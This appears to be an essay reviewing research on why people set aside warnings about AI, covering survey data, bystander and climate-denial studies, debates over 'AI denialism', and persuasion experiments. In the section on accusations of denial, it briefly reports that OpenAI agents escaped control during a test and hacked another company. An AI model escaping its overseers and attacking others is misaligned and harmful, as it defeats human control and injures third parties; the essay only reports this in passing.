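A survey by SWPS University in Poland asked a representative sample of 1,029 adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely AI was to harm the working or private life of different groups of people. The ratings rose slightly with social distance. Compared with the risk to themselves and those close to them, respondents rated the risk 1.2 points higher for the average person in their town, 2.4 points higher for the average citizen, and 3.7 points higher for the average person in the world. The university's report suggests that people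 who see AI as other people's problem find it easier to put off preparing, but these differences seem too small to explain much procrastination.

Barrera Jimenez, Arroyo Barriguete and colleagues (2025), in *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment*, also found that workers expected AI to affect other people's jobs more than their own. People who knew more about AI showed less of this bias, and those in healthcare, law and public administration showed the most. But the sample was only 201 people recruited through social media. Some of the respondents' expectations may also be accurate, since a nurse who expects AI to change her job less than a copywriter's may be right. Only 31.8 percent expected AI to have a more positive effect on their own job than on others'.

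Workers' fears also partly reflect their exposure to AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that 40 percent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. Earlier waves of automation mostly threatened routine manual work, so white-collar workers seem to have noticed that this wave is different. Workers in Denmark and especially India who actively used AI on the job even reversed the usual pattern, seeing more risk to their own work and less to society.

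More workers now fear for their own jobs, too. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share rose from 21 percent in April 2025 to 30 percent in March 2026. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports a poll of workers earning less than $50,000 a year, in which 49 percent thought they could lose their job to AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026, which Konduparty reported for The American Bazaar, found that 53 percent of Americans worried AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work. These questions are easier to say yes to than Quinnipiac's, since "could" covers remote possibilities and a household may have several earners. Still, the answers show that many people don't think they are immune.

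A study with an outside benchmark provides better evidence of misjudgment. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers and found that their firms systematically underestimated how much of the work machines could do. Information about automation raised the advisers' estimates of the risk but did not change their short-run hiring plans. They expected higher productivity and new tasks, so they may have believed the information and still seen no reason to hire fewer people.

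### Waiting for others to react

Normality bias is the assumption that things will go on working as they always have, even when a disaster has begun. The US National Weather Service saw something like it after a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011. Its assessors interviewed nearly 100 people and found that most did not take shelter at the first warning but looked outside, turned on the television or waited for another signal. Their hesitation was partly learned, because many had often heard the town's sirens without seeing a tornado.

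People also look to one another when judging whether a warning is serious. In *Group inhibition of bystander intervention in emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke poured into the room through a vent. Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 reported the smoke within six minutes. Of ten who sat with two actors instructed to ignore it, only one reported it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. Each participant in these groups could see two others staying calm, and apparently took that as evidence that nothing was wrong.

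*The bystander-effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined experiments with more than 7,000 participants in total and confirmed that people help less when others are present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise these more easily. The public has so far seen no sign of danger from transformative AI that is as easy to recognise as smoke.

Everyone in an office might privately wonder about AI, see colleagues carrying on as usual, and conclude that there is no hurry. No experiment seems to have tested this. Pew found in 2016 that some 80 percent of American workers expected their own profession to exist largely in its current form 50 years later (Fortune, 2016). The workers may have assumed that things would stay the same, or they may have judged sensibly from what computers could do at the time.

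For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) looked for forms of denial by interviewing 13 people in fields such as finance, technology and public administration. They asked participants to imagine a massive cyberattack that disrupted daily life. Many felt powerless and regarded the rise of AI as inevitable, an attitude the study calls "resigned acceptance". With 13 people, no control group and deliberately frightening scenarios, the study can suggest ideas for later research but can't show how common denial is. Whether resignation counts as denial is also debatable, since a bank employee who thinks she can't stop AI is probably correct.

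### Not wanting to know

Some people would rather not receive a warning at all. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews research on this behaviour in economics and psychology. It defines people as actively avoiding information if they know it is available and would turn it down even if it were free. Someone who changes the channel when a forecast comes on might fit this definition, but someone too busy to come across the forecast does not.

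Investors provide unusually good evidence because their online accounts record when they log in. Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Attention*, found that daily logins to online retirement accounts fell by 9.5 percent after market declines. Checking a balance takes little effort, and a falling market should, if anything, make the balance more interesting. The natural explanation is that investors expect bad news and avoid looking. But Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014), in *The meerkat effect*, found that British investors checked their portfolios more after both good and bad days, so the behaviour isn't universal.

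Avoidance can also be sensible. Someone saving for a pension thirty years away may do better if she ignores a bad week in the market than if she panics and sells. People also refuse some medical tests for diseases that have no treatment. If a worker can do nothing about AI, an accurate estimate of when it will take her job may only make her anxious for longer.

Research on AI has no equivalent of the login records. A researcher could offer workers a free and credible estimate of their job's exposure to automation, count how many decline it, and then repeat the offer with a funded retraining place attached. If far fewer workers declined the second offer, helplessness would be the better explanation. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that the public is deliberately avoiding information about AI is speculation. A growing share of Americans have heard "a lot" about AI, which makes wholesale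 avoidance unlikely.

### Disliked remedies and loyal groups

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the solution they would have to accept. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, described different ways of dealing with climate change to Americans, then asked them about the same scientific statement on rising temperatures. When the remedy was government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement indicated, compared with 55 percent when it was free-market innovation such as green technology. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy.

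Campbell and Kay found solution aversion on both sides of politics and on different subjects. In another of their studies, people who favoured gun control judged violent home break-ins to be a smaller problem when the proposed answer was looser gun laws. Researchers have tested solution aversion much less often than unrealistic optimism, so the exact size of the effect is very uncertain.

Similar motives could shape beliefs about AI. A shop owner who hates universal basic income has a motive to doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment, and an investor in AI companies has a motive to doubt that powerful models are dangerous. Having a motive does not prove bias, however, and no experiment appears to have varied the remedy for an AI risk and then measured belief in the risk itself. Such an experiment would be useful because campaigners usually present the danger and their preferred law together.

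Group loyalty can also lead people to set warnings aside. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 US adults for *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, to test the common idea that people worry too little about climate change because they don't understand science. On average, people with better scientific knowledge and number skills were very slightly less worried, the opposite of what that idea implies. Concern rose with ability among people with egalitarian and communitarian values and fell among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their abilities to fit the evidence to their group's position. This can be rational for an individual, since her opinion has almost no effect on the climate but she may lose friends if she disagrees with her group.

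Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, found the same polarization on climate change, evolution and stem-cell research in a different national survey. They found little of it on nanotechnology and genetically modified food, on which American political groups had not taken such clear sides. The pattern is better established than its explanation. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, pointed out that people in different groups also start with different beliefs and trust different sources. Two honest people could therefore read the same evidence and end up disagreeing more, without either trying to protect an identity.

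AI currently looks more like nanotechnology than like climate change in this respect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than President Trump. On AI regulation, 24 percent said the two would have been about the same, a larger share than for any other policy in the survey, and Republicans and Democrats gave that answer equally often. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI, while 89 and 78 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Democrats are more strongly concerned, but few Republicans have so far made unconcern about AI part of being a Republican. That could change if one party claims the issue as its own.

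### Limited attention and distance

Parents with a sick child and an overdue bill may have no attention left for AI. Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies how people respond to climate risk, helped popularise a strong version of this idea, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that as people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Early support came from farmers in Argentina, who worried less about politics when a forecast gave them more reason to worry about the weather.

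COVID-19 provided a much larger test of the hypothesis, and a British survey gave it little support. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their concern about climate change had hardly declined, and they judged it a bigger threat than the virus. However, *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry in 2019 to 2021 Twitter discussions* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) reported that people posted less about climate change when the pandemic got worse.

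Both results can be true if attention is more limited than worry. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, found evidence for limited attention but not for limited worry. This fits the polls on AI fairly well, since someone can worry steadily about AI for years and still name the economy when a pollster allows only one answer.

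The one direct test on AI is also evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. The University of Zurich reported that in experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in 2025, people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed just as alert to its present harms, such as discrimination and disinformation. This goes against some critics' argument that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi compared two worries about the same technology, though, so worry about rent could still leave people less room to worry about AI.

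Distance is another popular explanation for why people set warnings aside. According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about events that are distant in time or place, uncertain, or likely to affect strangers. Campaigners have often concluded that they should make climate change feel local and immediate. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The psychological distance of climate change*, surveyed 1,822 people in Britain and found that those who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned. But people who are already concerned may read more about climate change and come to see it as close, so the survey can't show which caused which.

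Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed later evidence and found that most people already see climate change as happening now, and that making it feel closer does not reliably make them act. Distance is an even weaker explanation for why people set aside warnings about AI, because about half of the Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected superhuman AI within five years. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, earlier arrival dates made respondents only slightly more anxious about their jobs.

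### Knowing and not talking

The American sociologist Kari Norgaard studied a whole town, rather than individuals or people in a single room. In the winter of 2000–2001 she lived in a rural community in western Norway, which she calls Bygdaby in her book *Living in Denial* (2011). Snow came about two months late that winter. The ski slope opened in December with artificial snow, and the lake ice was too thin for fishing. Newspapers linked the weather to global warming, and so did residents when Norgaard asked about it.

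Yet residents seldom raised climate change themselves. Norgaard interviewed 46 people, read the local papers, and went to political meetings and social gatherings. People mentioned the strange weather as small talk and then dropped the subject. They told her that thinking about climate change made them feel afraid, guilty and helpless. Guilt was especially awkward in a country that has grown rich on oil and whose people think of themselves as close to nature. Conversational habits helped residents avoid these feelings. Teachers had to stay hopeful for their pupils, political meetings were for matters the town could settle, and nobody wanted to spoil an evening with friends.

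Norgaard's fieldwork over a winter in one town established that a community can be well informed and worried about climate change while showing very little of it in public. She called this socially organised denial. It is close to Cohen's implicatory denial, except that neighbours maintain it together. Other researchers can't replicate the fieldwork as they can a laboratory task, and a critic could interpret the same observations differently. People everywhere avoid hopeless topics at dinner, and a town council that discusses the school roof instead of the world's climate may just know the limits of its powers.

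People who keep quiet about a concern can wrongly conclude that few others share it. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. In *Americans experience a false social reality*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what share of Americans supported major climate policies. The average estimates were 37 to 43 percent, while actual support was 66 to 80 percent. Both liberals and conservatives guessed too low.

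Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, extended the question to about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but the average respondent thought only 43 percent of others would. Eighty-nine percent wanted their government to do more. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that the underestimate is regular enough for language models to reproduce. Respondents did not have to give any money, so actual willingness is probably lower than 69 percent. Some of the apparent underestimate may be a realistic view of how others would behave if they had to pay.

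Misjudging what others think can keep people silent, and their silence can sustain the misjudgment. Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, found that people who wrongly thought others were unconcerned about climate change were less willing to discuss it, partly because they feared appearing less competent. Research on AI has mostly studied whether people want to use it, and has found the opposite error. People underestimate how positive others feel about AI, which makes them less keen to adopt it themselves. Seventy-four percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. One extra poll question could show whether they know that most of the country broadly agrees with them.

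### Error, overload and denial

Denial in the narrow sense requires a motive for rejecting the warning. By that test, several of the best-documented mechanisms do not qualify.

| Mechanism | Best description | Direct evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | Error | None; only an analogy and answers about pace |
| Unrealistic optimism | Mostly error, with some comfort in it | Several surveys; small bias in the best one |
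| Normality bias and waiting for others | Error, often from experience of false alarms | 13 interviews and a 2016 poll |
| Avoiding information | Denial, unless knowing would be no use | None |
| Solution aversion | Denial | None |
| Protecting group identity | Denial, or different trusted sources | Weak party differences so far |
| Limited attention | Overload | One set of experiments, against a fixed pool of worry |
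| Distance | Neither; a weak explanation | Little effect in one experiment |
| Shared silence | Denial, kept up by a group | None |
| Misjudging others' views | Error about other people | Only on willingness to use AI |

These categories overlap. Conservatives in the study by Lammers and colleagues misjudged the growth of the virus more than liberals did, which suggests that political loyalty can influence even what looks like an arithmetic error. Weinstein's students may have overlooked their classmates' advantages partly because doing so was pleasant. The distinction is still useful for judging whether more information would help. Three sentences of explanation reduced exponential growth bias, but the residents of Bygdaby already had the information a leaflet would have given them.

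The mechanisms closest to denial have the least direct evidence for AI. Researchers established them mainly by studying climate change, where decades of temperature records support the warning. Forecasts of transformative AI have no such record, so an experimenter cannot simply assume that disbelief is a mistake. Party loyalties are also much weaker on AI than on the climate, and many people use AI at work every week, so they can compare the warnings with their own experience. Disaster studies have a different limitation, because people who hear a tornado siren have one obvious thing to do within minutes, while the average worker has no equivalent response to a warning about AI.

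Findings about growth and attention probably carry over best to AI, since they depend less on the subject matter. But a 9.5 percent fall in logins still leaves most investors looking at their accounts, and the Polish respondents placed themselves only a few points below everyone else. Effects this small can't explain the wide gap between thinking extinction from AI likely and making AI a top issue. A full household budget and a question that allows only two answers might explain much of it.

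## Whether doubt about AI is denial

Psychologists have barely tested whether people are in denial about AI, but several writers say they are. One accuses the public of denial, another the press, and a third the political left.

### The accusation

Louis Rosenberg, chief executive of the company Unanimous AI, accused the public in a guest article for VentureBeat in late 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 model had drawn mixed reviews that summer, and commentators were declaring that AI progress had slowed and that the industry was a bubble. Rosenberg's argument runs roughly like this:

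1. AI is far more capable than most computer scientists predicted five years ago, and it is still improving fast.
2. Much of the public nevertheless believes that AI is faltering and that its output is "slop".
3. The prospect of losing "cognitive supremacy" to machines is very disturbing, and denial is the first stage of grief.
4. So talk of a bubble is a "societal defense mechanism", and it will leave people less prepared.

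The claim about capability has held up well, but Rosenberg gives no evidence that grief explains the mistaken belief. A person could think AI is faltering because a chatbot gave her the wrong train time, or because she read it in a newspaper. Rosenberg also cites, as evidence against a bubble, a Deloitte survey in which 85 percent of organisations had raised their AI investment in 2025, but investment rises in bubbles too. And 71 percent of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public is in denial.

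The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, accuses respected news outlets:

1. In most fields, AI systems already rival all but the most gifted people.
2. Such abilities will transform the economy, however the systems produce them and however slowly firms and hospitals reorganise.
3. The outlets keep publishing articles that call AI incompetent, dismiss it as a "stochastic parrot" that merely imitates text, or predict little economic effect.
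4. So they are in denial about a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.

Mounk's charge of denial is fair against Jia Tolentino of The New Yorker, who attacked ChatGPT while admitting she had never used it. The charge is harder to support against the economists he also counts as denialists, because he concedes that the promised productivity gains and the mass disruption of office work have not arrived. His disagreement with them is about the future. Mounk also admits that he finds it hard to act on what he believes about AI, which is closer to Cohen's implicatory denial than anything he shows in the economists.

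The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, accuses his own side, the left, of treating AI as the right once treated climate change:

1. Climate deniers retreated from one objection to the next as the evidence defeated each: no warming, then no human cause, then no great harm, then no affordable remedy.
2. AI sceptics have retreated in the same way, from "it only imitates" to "it will never reason", "no serious business uses it" and "it's a bubble".
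3. So AI sceptics are in denial too, and they leave less time to prepare because AI moves faster than the climate.

To show that skeptics have retreated from one objection to the next, Bregman would have to find the same people making each one. He names Noam Chomsky, who dismissed ChatGPT in 2023, and Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who helped coin "stochastic parrots" in 2021, but he doesn't show any of them moving on to the later objections. If a linguist says that chatbots can't reason and an investor says that chatbot revenue won't cover costs, neither has changed position.

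The evidence for AI risk also differs from the evidence for climate change. Bregman compares the rising line of carbon dioxide to a chart from METR, a research group that tests AI, which shows that the coding tasks AI can complete on its own grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to six hours in 2025. Carbon dioxide warms the planet by well-understood physics, but AI's ability to complete longer coding tasks would lead to mass unemployment or a catastrophe only if several other things happened too.

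Bregman stretches the term furthest when he calls demands for a moratorium the left's version of climate denial. A moratorium may be a bad policy, but someone who wants one because she thinks AI is dangerous has accepted the warning. Futrelle (2026), writing from the left in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, applies the label to people who still dismiss AI's dangers after OpenAI's agents escaped control during a test and hacked another company. These people might include enthusiasts who think AI is extremely capable, the opposite of the deniers Rosenberg had in mind.

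### The replies

In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) responds to a version of Rosenberg's essay published on the website Big Think. She objects that the label of denial portrays opponents of AI as frightened or ill-informed, when they have examined the industry's premises and refused them. She rejects the ideas that AI is inevitable, that it will bring unlimited productivity, and even that "AI" is one thing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the term to a grant proposal for a summer project in 1956 and points out that people now apply it to chess programs, translation software, chatbots and systems that predict protein shapes.

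Her point about refusal is strong, because a union can fight automated scheduling, and a town can fight a data centre, without any opinion on how capable next year's models will be. Sharon Goldman, who covers AI for Fortune, made a similar point about the wider public in December 2025, writing that people want to know about jobs, costs and who benefits, and that their scepticism is "a rational response" to what is at stake. The argument about the word "AI" is a weaker answer to Rosenberg, because whether a program solves a particular problem doesn't depend on what its makers call it.

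In *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published by Mind Matters, the lawyer Richard Stevens complains that Rosenberg quotes no deniers. Stevens also points out that Rosenberg shifts from "denialism" (rejecting established facts) to "denial" (a reaction to distress), which lets Rosenberg treat disagreement as a symptom of distress. Stevens accepts that some statements would deserve the label, such as the claim that nobody uses large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

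The critics also point out that Rosenberg runs an AI company. But Bender has a book to sell, *The AI Con*, and Mind Matters belongs to an institute committed to human exceptionalism. Bregman answers the charge of self-interest by saying that academics with no stake in AI companies have also moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Someone's interest in the outcome is a good reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't settle whether they are right.

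Narayanan and Kapoor concede much more than Bender does. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect AI to spread over decades because firms, laws and habits have to change around it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution and said "We're not AI skeptics". By Karnofsky's original definition, they expect transformative AI and dispute only its speed. Some critics think even this concedes too much. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects the word "normal" as well.

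### What sceptics got right and wrong

The word "sceptic" covers people who doubt what AI can do now, people who doubt that it will keep improving quickly, and people who doubt that it will change society soon. Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024) objected to the journalist Casey Newton's division of the field into those who think AI is "real and dangerous" and those who think it is "fake and it sucks".

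Morris (2026), in *VET*, offers a finer division, separating views of how well AI works from views of how fast it will improve, spread and have effects. Morris puts Bender and the psychologist Gary Marcus under "AI Denial" and Narayanan and Kapoor under "AI Normalcy", and criticises both positions along with hype and doom. Morris sees an apparent contradiction in claiming that AI doesn't work and that it will take people's jobs, but both can be true, since a manager can replace good translators with a bad program.

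A person can take AI's abilities and risks seriously while doubting that it has raised productivity much so far, as the economist Jason Furman does. Furman (2026) wrote in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* on 1 November that about ten people with AI could do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with a staff of about 35 when he ran it. He worried that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" would get in the way of an honest debate. Eight days later, Furman (2026) described the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*.

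Doubts about AI's abilities have fared worst. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. That December, Goldman reported on a paper that concluded language models could not yet work as scientists. Eleven months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The problem, which concerns prime numbers, had been open since 1859. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement.

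One can still doubt whether AI's success in mathematics will extend to work that is harder to check. A computer can check a proof line by line, but it can't check in the same way whether an experiment was worth running. The phrase "stochastic parrot" failed as a guide to what language models would be able to do, but it was also partly a claim about whether they understand, which their ability to write proofs doesn't settle.

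Within a year, test results had contradicted the claims of late 2025 that AI progress had stalled. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of it and frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, which is enough to rule out a stall on this test, and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. METR's measurements also count against a stall. According to Williams, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024.

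**How fast society changes.** People who expected slow economic effects have had much better evidence so far. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI and would exist even if the data centres turned out to be useless. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds only small changes in productivity and employment from using AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

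*AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) gives an example of how headline figures can mislead. US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. A measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder grew only 0.2 percent over the year.

Furman is more hopeful about the future. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that productivity growth might rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, as Feng (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). At 2.5 percent, output per hour would double in 28 years instead of 47. At the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for, it would double in about seven years.

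Small effects through 2026 are weak evidence about 2030, however. In a joint article for Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, agreed that AI would work mainly as an ordinary tool until someone built a much more general system. Both sides therefore expected roughly the small effects that Furman found. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. The comparison is imperfect because a productivity boom was already under way when Krugman wrote, whereas Furman can't yet find a clear one from AI.

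### Telling denial from doubt

An observer can't see a sceptic's motives, but she can see how the sceptic treats evidence over time. Three questions help:

- Can the person name evidence that would change their mind?
- Do they change it when that evidence arrives?
- Do they hold welcome claims to the same standard as unwelcome ones?

Narayanan and Kapoor do well on these. They name what would count against their view, such as recursive self-improvement. In Asterisk, they also agreed to predictions that existing benchmarks will probably be saturated by 2028, but that AI will still fail at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. They were also hard on their own supporters. When disappointment with GPT-5 brought them new readers, they warned in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that these converts might not understand the thesis, and asked how good people's evidence could be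 if a single product changed their minds.

Doubt can be honest and reasonable and still be a poor guide to when to prepare. A doubter who would be convinced only by recursive self-improvement may see it too late to prepare. Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls "responsible AI scepticism", but he accepts that its arguments are not decisive and concludes that the chance of very fast change should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

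Marcus is a harder case. After OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) said in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever trick that worked only where a computer could check the answers. He listed what he would need to know, including the failure rate and the training method. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but insisted that current AI could not have done it without Alpöge's guidance.

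Marcus had already asked in October whether such success would carry over beyond mathematics, and another proof, however spectacular, doesn't answer that. His response could look like a retreat to the next objection, but he accepted the new fact within two days and kept the part of his view that it didn't affect. A better test of him is whether he will give up that part if AI does equally well in a field without automatic checking.

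Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that give people understanding. Anyone who used that definition to conclude that AI can't do mathematics would be avoiding the question of what AI can do by redefining a word. But a mathematician can accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still want to know why it is true. Philosophers raised much the same complaint after a computer helped prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, so it did not begin as an excuse for dismissing AI.

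The clearest failure is accepting a welcome claim without checking it. Alpöge had released 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and the Lean community verified it. Yet many people spread a supposed refutation, as Singal (2026) recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale*. Anyone who demanded a check of the proof but shared the refutation without one applied a double standard.

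Confident believers in AI should face the same questions as doubters. Rosenberg doesn't say what would convince him that AI was a bubble, and if he treats disagreement as a symptom of grief, he can only take more disagreement as further evidence of grief. Bregman looks closely at a study of failed corporate AI projects that conflicts with his argument, and finds that its headline figure of 95 percent included companies that had never tried such a project. He is less careful with a METR chart that supports his argument. He doesn't mention that tasks on the chart count as within AI's reach if it succeeds half the time, and he presents a measure of coding as the growth of "AI capabilities" in general.

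Some believers in transformative AI have made testable predictions or conceded points to skeptics. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, published a scenario in 2021 of how AI would develop up to 2026, which Williams says has held up surprisingly well. According to dkalish in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, conceded in a 2025 debate with Kapoor that the slow view was plausible. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. Believers should name such warning signs, but they should also say what would make them less afraid.

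People who expect fast AI progress can also read too much into one success. In about a week after the Riemann proof, the odds on a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP, another famous open problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50. Mowshowitz, who expects fast progress himself, called this an overreaction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had been more careful at a dinner the night before the announcement. When someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years away, he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

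Failed forecasts can make people too skeptical of prediction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Newport responded to the failure in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* by giving up on predictions and looking only at the effects of existing technology. But according to Bregman, AI was writing more than 90 percent of the code in leading labs by mid-2026, so for programmers the forecast may have been early rather than wrong.

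These questions work for people who publish their views and put dates on them. A voter who tells a pollster that AI is overhyped usually says it once, and the pollster rarely asks why. Pollsters could learn more by asking these voters what would change their minds, then asking again a year later whether it had happened.

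## Experiments that try to change minds about AI

Survey experiments can show whether reading about AI makes people worried, because the researchers choose at random who reads what. If a poll finds that people who read more about AI are more worried, the reason could be that worried people read more about it.

### Bringing the date closer

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the experiment that comes closest to testing Amodei's complaint, published in The Journal of Politics in 2025. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each of these groups was given a different date for this "transformative AI", either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group got no timeline.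 Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on job retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

Reading an earlier date, such as 2026 rather than 2060, generally raised neither concern about job loss nor support for any of the policies, according to the article's abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). This counts against the idea that people neglect to prepare because the change seems far away. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups and compared them with the control group, the readers were more concerned about technological unemployment but no more supportive of the policies.

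A later summary from UC Merced reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggested that the distant date may have seemed more credible. With three texts and several questions, one significant result could also be due to chance.

They concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". That is one explanation among several, and the others would call for different remedies.

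Readers may have disbelieved the early dates. In March 2024 the first group read that AI could replace teachers and nurses in about two years, a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Menon and Zhang acknowledged that the experiment didn't test how credible people found the forecasts.

People may also judge policies on grounds that have little to do with AI. Someone who thinks the state shouldn't pay people who don't work will oppose a basic income whether transformative AI arrives in 2026 or 2060, and someone who got nothing out of a retraining course will doubt the next one.

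Or the texts may have been too weak, since a few paragraphs in an online survey have to compete with everything else respondents have read about AI that year. The texts may also have told most readers something they already thought, because five months later 64 percent of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs.

Finally, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Suppose each of the four groups had about 610 people and a policy question had a yes-or-no answer. If one text raised support from 50 to 55 percent, the difference between two groups would more often than not have failed to reach statistical significance.

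### A politician's speech

A larger experiment helps narrow down these explanations. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Random groups read a statement by a made-up politician. The optimistic politician promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one mentioned both possibilities. A control group read nothing.

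In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic statement influenced people who were initially pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement made optimists in particular more likely to mention job losses.

All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, and by similar amounts. This suggests that the warning itself probably isn't what persuades people. Perhaps any political speech about AI reminds them that policies exist. The exception was a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement favoured more than readers of the optimistic one did. Overall, the results fit the idea that people judge most of these policies on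 grounds other than whether they have just read something optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether people would take action. Participants could choose an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition on Change.org and then follow a link to sign it. Forty-five percent of the control group said they were willing to sign one. The pessimistic speech left that share about the same, and the other two lowered it by around three percentage points. Only about 3 percent of the sample actually signed.

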